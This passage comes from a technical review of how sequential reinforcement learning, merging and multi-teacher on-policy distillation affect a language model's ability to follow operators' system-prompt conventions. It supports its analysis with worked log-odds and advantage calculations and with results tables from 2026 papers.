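The exception matters because operators' conventions create the conditions for it. Suppose a customer asks two companies, in the same words, how to reset a password. Company A's system prompt forbids lists, and company B's requires numbered steps. An answer that earns the reward for one company fails for the other.

Most of the reasons for expecting little forgetting don't apply here. If a developer trains on A's prompts and then on B's, plain prose earns reward in the first stage but not in the second. The developer also can't separate the prompts by topic, because both companies' customers ask the same things and only the system prompt differs.

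The outcome depends on how much of an update on B's prompts carries over to A's. Let $\rho$ be that share, measured in the log-odds of using a list, and suppose it is the same in both directions. Both companies start at log-odds of 0, or 50% lists. The first stage lowers A's log-odds to −4, which also lowers B's to $-4\rho$. The second stage raises B's to +4, and a share $\rho$ of that rise goes to A:

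$$\text{A's final log-odds} = -4 + \rho\,(4 + 4\rho)$$

| Carry-over $\rho$ | Lists for A after its own stage | Lists for A after B's stage | Lists for B after B's stage | Final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 98% | 96 points |
| 0.5 | 2% | 27% | 98% | 71 points |
| 0.9 | 2% | 94% | 98% | 4 points |

With high carry-over, the model treats the two prompts as nearly the same and follows whichever convention it learned last. Its compliance with B's prompt looks high throughout, so a team that tests only the newest customer would miss the problem. Training on both companies' prompts together would penalise the model in every batch for treating them alike and reward it for reading the system prompt, as in the crossed mixture of maths and chat. The calculation is only an illustration, because neither NVIDIA report measures carry-over between contradictory system prompts.

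### Agents that move between environments

Two studies from March 2026 help show how far the optimistic results extend. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models in five text-based environments, including an online shop, a crafting game and a simulated household. They tried all 20 ordered pairs of environments, training in one and then the other. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.5 in the shop after training there, and 86.3 after it had also trained in the game.

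Training in all five environments in sequence worked about as well as training on them together. In long sequences, though, the model could show what Xi and colleagues call "relatively pronounced forgetting" on the household task and a search task. These tasks also gained least from training in the other environments. Their rewards are all-or-nothing, and their environments reject any action that isn't in the right form.

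One of the study's environments, a grid world called BabyAI, lists the available actions at every step. After training only there, the 7-billion-parameter model's score in the shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues concluded from its behaviour that it had come to depend on the list and struggled to choose valid actions without one. But the same training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's shop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

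Each environment has its own observations and actions, so the agent can easily tell which one it is in. Low forgetting under those conditions is weak evidence that forgetting would also be low when two system prompts differ by one sentence.

### Robots that needed three protections

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained simulated robots on one task after another. Their basic method combined on-policy reinforcement learning, a large pretrained model and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it:

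$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are narrow, so together they contain far fewer numbers than $W_0$. Removing any one of the three parts had severe effects:

| Version | Forgetting, percentage points | Final success on trained tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 0.3 | 81.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning in place of reinforcement learning | 78.7 | 29.9% |
| Small network in place of the large model | 11.4 | 13.1% |
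| No LoRA | 40.9 | 7.3% |

The small network's 11.4 understates its decline. The measure counts only what the robot loses after its training on a task, and this network's overall success had dropped by 54 points from where it started.

The basic method also did better than EWC, which ended at 66.1% on the same tasks. Like the basic method, EWC led to almost no forgetting, but its penalty held back new learning.

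A further test suggests that LoRA helps by spreading changes evenly across layers as well as by limiting their size. A much wider version of LoRA made changes about as complex, on average, as ordinary training of all the weights, but lost only 0.6 points to forgetting. Ordinary training had changed some layers far more than others.

On-policy reinforcement learning alone was therefore not enough to prevent forgetting in these robots. Lai and colleagues, by contrast, used it to update every parameter of a large model and still found little forgetting. Hu and colleagues note the difference from earlier work on language models, but their experiments don't identify its cause.

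Their main results come from the Spatial, Object and Long suites of LIBERO, where several robots completed most tasks without any instructions. A robot could therefore show no forgetting there even if it had stopped using its instructions. The Goal suite would be a better test.

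## Separate teachers for each domain, combined in one model

A developer can train a separate copy of the model for each domain and combine the copies at the end, to avoid the forgetting that sequential training can cause. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), the copies become teachers for a single student. In the largest comparisons, the student follows instructions nearly as well as the instruction-following teacher, but so does a model trained on a plain mixture of tasks. The evidence is mainly compliance rates, with no baseline for how often the models show the same behaviour without being instructed to.

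### How one student learns from several teachers

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, divide the method into three stages. Supervised fine-tuning first gives one model basic skills in every domain. Copies of this model then go through reinforcement learning separately, each on one domain with its own rewards and settings. In the last stage the specialists stop learning, and another copy of the fine-tuned model becomes the student. For each prompt:

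1. The student writes an answer.
2. The prompt's domain label, such as "maths", determines which specialist acts as the teacher.
3. The teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens, given the prompt and the tokens before it.
4. The trainer updates the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The advantage of the token $y_t$ is the difference between two log-probabilities:

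$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose an operator forbids lists, and the student can either open a bullet point or start a sentence:

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet point | 40% | 5% | −2.08 |
| Start of a sentence | 60% | 95% | +0.46 |

If the student writes the bullet point, the advantage is $\ln(0.05/0.40) = -2.08$, and the update makes a bullet point less likely in that position. Ma and colleagues limit advantages to between -5 and 5 to keep training stable.

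MOPD gives the bullet point its own advantage, whereas GRPO would give it the advantage of the whole answer. MOPD also provides a signal when every rollout obeys the rule, and that signal disappears only where student and teacher agree. On average, the updates reduce $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{student}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}})$, which is smallest when the student copies the teacher exactly, including the teacher's unwanted habits. A maths specialist that writes lists despite instructions not to will teach the student to do the same on maths prompts.

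### The same specialists combined in different ways

Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with the alternatives on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using maths, instruction following and software engineering. Every method started from the same fine-tuned model. Two of them merge the specialists' parameters without further training. If $\theta_0$ is the starting model and $\theta_d$ the specialist for domain $d$, averaging $K$ specialists gives

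$$\theta_{\text{average}} = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_d (\theta_d - \theta_0)$$

Task arithmetic replaces $1/K$ with a coefficient that the developer chooses.

Because the specialists improved by very different amounts, Ma and colleagues put each domain on a common scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{starting model}}{\text{specialist} - \text{starting model}}$$

A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the combined model equals the specialist. On instruction following, for example, the starting model averaged 63.4% over IFBench and IFEval, the specialist averaged 87.0%, and the MOPD student averaged 85.9%. The student's score is therefore 22.4/23.5, or 0.95.

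| Method | Maths | Instruction following | Software | Average | IFBench, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42.7 |
| Specialist for each domain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 78.4 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.882 | 75.0 |
| Sequential reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.775 | 77.1 |
| SFT on specialists' answers | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.824 | 81.0 |
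| Averaged parameters | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.328 | 53.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.857 | 78.2 |
| MOPD | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.937 | 77.9 |

MOPD has the best average, but its lead over mixed training is small. Nearly two-thirds of that lead comes from the software test, where MOPD scores 1.6 percentage points higher, or eight of 500 tasks.

Mixed training raised IFBench from 42.7% to 75.0% (last column), which is evidence against the claim that multi-task reinforcement learning generally destroys instruction following. The specialist reached 78.4%, a difference of about ten prompts, which is roughly what sampling error alone could produce. But mixed training directly rewarded the model for obeying constraints on 35% of the prompts in each batch, so the result doesn't show what happens to constraints that training never rewards.

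Averaging did badly on everything, probably because it keeps only a third of each specialist's parameter change. Task arithmetic can keep more, and it lost no performance on instruction following. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning on different tasks produces parameter changes that hardly overlap.

MOPD works best with teachers that resemble the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced the maths specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at maths, the student's score on AIME 2026 dropped from 65.3% to 51.6%, below the 54.5% it had before distillation. The larger model's token probabilities were further from the student's at the start, with an average divergence of 0.19 compared with 0.04 for the specialist. A developer may therefore be unable to use another company's model as a teacher, even if that model follows instructions well.

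Xiaomi used MOPD to train MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. The student beat its teachers on five of seven tests. Its largest shortfall was on IFBench, where it scored 66.7% against its teacher's 68.9%. It had started at 55.4%, so it closed 84% of the gap to its teacher.

### A comparison that favours mixing

*To Mix or To Merge* tested the same choice four months earlier on a model with 4 billion parameters and five domains, and found almost no difference between mixing and distillation:

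| Method | IFBench, % | Average of nine tests, % |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.4 | 48.0 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 59.2 | 61.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 61.6 | 60.2 |
| Averaged parameters | 40.8 | 53.7 |

Mixed training used 58% of the computing time that distillation needed, because distillation requires training five specialists first. The researchers also merged the instruction specialist with each of the other four in turn, using a method that resolves conflicts between parameter changes. No merge lowered the instruction specialist's IFBench score by more than 0.7 points.

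*To Mix or To Merge* did find one drawback of mixing. It tested how well each model could judge whether its own answers were right by comparing the model's verdicts with the true results. When given their full reasoning on IFEval prompts, the starting model scored 72.3% as a judge, the distilled model 66.5% and the mixed model only 27.5%. When given just the final answer, the mixed model scored 80.5%. The paper's explanation is that the reasoning often states a plan, such as writing exactly three bullet points, and the judge gives credit for the plan even when the answer departs from it. A mixed model may therefore follow instructions well but judge its own compliance poorly.

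### How much each teacher's feedback counts

MOPD doesn't always beat mixed reinforcement learning. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) combined specialists in maths, code and instruction following in SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. Plain MOPD recovered 35.6% of the specialists' overall improvement, compared with 49.3% for mixed reinforcement learning and 71.7% for task arithmetic. Instruction following did worst under MOPD.

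They traced much of the problem to the length of the answers. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3% of the training prompts, but their answers averaged 409 tokens, while maths and code answers averaged about 10,500. The training loss gave every token equal weight, so the share of instruction following in it was only

$$\frac{0.203 \times 409}{0.203 \times 409 + 0.797 \times 10{,}500} \approx 1\%$$

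Gao and colleagues multiplied the weight of each instruction-following token by about 33, then shifted weight during training towards whichever domain was furthest from its teacher. They also recalculated the student's probabilities before every update. Recovery rose to 83.4%. Part of the increase came from making four updates per batch of rollouts, up from one in the first run. With that change alone, plain MOPD recovered about 54%.

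Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, found the opposite imbalance in Qwen3.5 models. Instruction-following answers again made up about 1% of the tokens, but at the start of training they supplied 94% of the combined gradient in the 4-billion-parameter model. Part of the reason is that this trainer averaged the loss within each answer first, which gives a short answer as much weight as a long one. But the share was still 88% when they averaged over tokens. The advantages from the instruction specialist also varied far more than those from the maths specialist.

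Their remedy multiplies each domain's advantages by

$$w_d = \frac{\sigma_{\text{all}}}{\sigma_d}$$

where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the advantages in that domain and $\sigma_{\text{all}}$ is the standard deviation over all domains together. They keep $w_d$ between 0.25 and 4. In most batches this cut instruction-following feedback to a quarter of its strength. The average over six tests rose by 1.2 to 2.4 points, depending on the size of the model, and most of the gain was in maths. Instruction following didn't suffer. In the 4-billion-parameter model it rose slightly, from 57.4% to 58.2%.

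Even so, task arithmetic and SFT on the specialists' answers both scored higher than the corrected MOPD at all three model sizes. In the model with 9 billion parameters, SFT averaged 62.6%, task arithmetic 60.5% and the corrected MOPD 59.6%. The methods used different amounts of training, so the comparison isn't strict, but it makes the case for MOPD weaker than it appears in Ma and colleagues' table.

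One group improved its model by greatly strengthening the instruction teacher's feedback, and the other by weakening it. A developer therefore can't tell which correction to make from the number of prompts or tokens in each domain. Measuring each domain's gradient, as Li and colleagues did, is a more direct way to decide.

### Conflict that separate teachers don't remove

Each teacher learns without interference, but the student still has to learn from all of them with one set of parameters. Gao and colleagues checked whether the teachers contradicted each other by having all three score every token. The highest probability was more than 2.7 times the lowest on only 0.62% of tokens, and on 3.9% of tokens in instruction-following answers. Leaving the tokens on which the teachers differed most out of training lowered the student's scores.

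Widespread disagreement is therefore an unlikely cause of the poor results, but a convention can depend on very few tokens. In a 409-token answer, 3.9% is about 16 tokens, and a single token can decide whether the student opens a list or starts a sentence.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, found that the damage depends on which domains share a student. Maths and code were compatible, but combining medicine with either hurt medical performance. A 4-billion-parameter student scored 41.0% on medical questions before training, 47.9% after learning from the medical teacher alone and 39.5% after learning from the medical and maths teachers together. The medical teacher came from a different model, which may have added to the conflict, although the student learned well enough when it was the only teacher.

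In their remedy, the other domain's teacher also scores the answer. If both teachers give a token a higher probability than the student originally did, or both give it a lower one, the trainer strengthens the update. If one gives a higher probability and the other a lower one, the trainer weakens the update. A second step removes part of any remaining conflict between the gradients, much as PCGrad does. The medical score rose to 48.2%, and the maths score rose from 46.0% to 47.6%.

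Tian and colleagues did not test instruction following, where the first step could do harm. Suppose the chat teacher has learned to write prose and the maths teacher tends to write lists. On a chat prompt, they will disagree at the tokens where the formatting convention applies, and the trainer will weaken the chat teacher's correction. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes a safer rule for this case. Every teacher guides every token, but when they conflict, the update follows the teacher for the prompt's domain.

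### Skills the student can't combine

A student that matches its teachers on familiar tests can still do poorly elsewhere. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems of one difficulty and tested it on harder ones. Across settings, distilled students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on problems of the difficulty they were trained on, but scored 2% to 16% below the model they had started from on the harder problems.

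Mixed reinforcement learning lowered scores on the harder problems by an average of 15.7 points, compared with 11.2 for MOPD. A stronger teacher didn't fix this by itself, but when 10% of the training problems came from a broader collection, the student beat the starting model on all five maths tests. Another partial remedy is to use the original model as an extra teacher on prompts from outside the specialist's domain. Adding coding prompts in this way raised the AIME 2025 score of a student trained on grade-school maths from 60.8% to 67.5%, and lowered its score on grade-school problems by only 0.2 points.

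Their results on combined skills are more relevant to instructions. One student learned coding from one teacher and how to handle long documents from another, and improved at both. But on coding questions about long documents, it scored 44%, the same as before training, while its teachers scored 50% and 58%. Across three such combinations, students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher.

Solving an equation while obeying "no commas" also combines two skills, and MathIF showed how often models fail at it. Wang and colleagues didn't test this combination, but their results make it doubtful that a student will learn it from a maths teacher and an instruction teacher that each teach only their own domain.

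### Two conventions within one domain

Choosing teachers by domain has a more basic limit. Consider again company A, which forbids lists, and company B, which requires numbered steps. Both sets of prompts count as customer support and go to the same teacher, so the student can learn to treat the companies differently only if that teacher already does:

| | Lists for A | Lists for B | Difference |
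|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher that mostly ignores the system prompt | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Teacher that obeys it | 2% | 98% | 96 points |

In MOPD, a student that copies its teacher perfectly ends with the teacher's instruction effect in that domain, even if its own was larger before. If reinforcement learning weakened the effect in the teacher, distillation will weaken it in the student too.

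The same problem arises when a prompt adds a constraint to a task from another domain. "Solve this equation without using a list" is labelled "maths", so the maths specialist scores the answer, even though its reinforcement learning never rewarded it for leaving out lists. The instruction specialist might have taught the rule, but it never scores the answer.

Recent systems still choose teachers in broadly this way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that picks between two teachers by task family, one for reasoning and agent tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. According to Gao and colleagues, Kimi K3, a large open model, has nine teachers that differ in domain and reasoning effort, so two prompts in one domain can have different teachers. *MOPD-Router* (2026) uses no domain labels and chooses or combines teachers token by token. But if every teacher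 in a pool lacks an instruction effect, none of them can teach it to the combined model.

The most direct remedy is a crossed mixture within each specialist's domain. The support specialist would train on the same customer questions under both companies' rules, with rewards that depend on the rule in the prompt. The maths specialist would get some problems with constraints attached. A developer could also train one teacher per convention, but that becomes impractical with thousands of operators.

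### Teachers that read the instruction

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following*, have tested a way to make the teacher's feedback depend more strongly on the stated instruction. The student writes an answer to a prompt with several constraints. The teacher scores that answer once with the full prompt, then again with each constraint removed in turn. For constraint $c_i$ in the set $C$, the signal at token $y_t$ is

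$$\delta_i(t) = \log P(y_t \mid \text{all of } C) - \log P(y_t \mid C \text{ without } c_i)$$

This signal resembles the instruction effect, measured in the teacher for one token. It is positive if the constraint makes the token more likely, and close to zero if it makes no difference. Zheng and colleagues add up the signals for all the constraints, limit the total to between −5 and 5, and add twice the result to the ordinary advantage.

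Suppose the only constraint forbids lists and the student opens a bullet point, which it does 10% of the time. The teacher gives the bullet point a probability of 5% with the constraint and 40% without it:

| Part of the signal | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advantage | $\ln(0.05/0.10)$ | −0.69 |
| Effect of the constraint | $2 \times \ln(0.05/0.40)$ | −4.16 |
| Total | | −4.85 |

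Ordinary distillation would discourage the bullet point only slightly, since the student's and teacher's predictions are nearly the same. The added term discourages it much more strongly, because the instruction is what makes the teacher unlikely to produce it.

The researchers used two pairs of Qwen models, with teachers that had already learned to follow instructions through GRPO:

| Model | IFBench, smaller pair | IFBench, Qwen3-4B pair | Average of seven tests, Qwen3-4B pair |
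|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.3 | 29.9 | 59.4 |
| Teacher | 32.1 | 32.5 | 62.8 |
| Ordinary distillation | 22.8 | 29.8 | 61.9 |
| With the effect of each constraint | 28.2 | 37.6 | 64.3 |

The 4-billion-parameter student scored 5 points higher than its teacher on IFBench. That figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because IFBench was one of three tests that Zheng and colleagues used to choose the method's settings. On the four tests they did not use for this, the gain over ordinary distillation averaged 1.4 points for this student and 3.1 for the smaller one.

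This directly tests feedback that depends on the stated instruction, but the training data contained no maths or code, so nothing competed with instruction following. The results only measure compliance, and the extra term may also have changed what the student does when no constraint is given. The method also needs a teacher that responds to the constraint. If the teacher writes bullet points 60% of the time with or without the constraint, $\delta_i$ is zero and the student learns nothing from it.

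*JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) comes closer to an operator's situation. It uses several teachers to train a model for physical devices. Each teacher receives the product's constraints along with the student's text, so its feedback can vary from product to product. The developers still match teachers to decisions by capability.

The student's input has to include the instruction, as the teacher's does. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher's input includes a list of criteria for each prompt, but the student's doesn't. This is useful for improving general quality, but if the criteria include "no lists" and the user's prompt doesn't, the student learns to avoid lists without being asked. That raises the student's unprompted rate, which can lower the instruction effect.

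A developer could test this on companies A and B by giving the student and teacher the same system prompts, mixing in maths and code, and counting lists with and without each rule, before and after distillation. Before distilling, the developer could also use Zheng and colleagues' calculation to check how much removing "no lists" from the prompt changes the teacher's probabilities. If they hardly change, the teacher needs more training on that rule before distillation.
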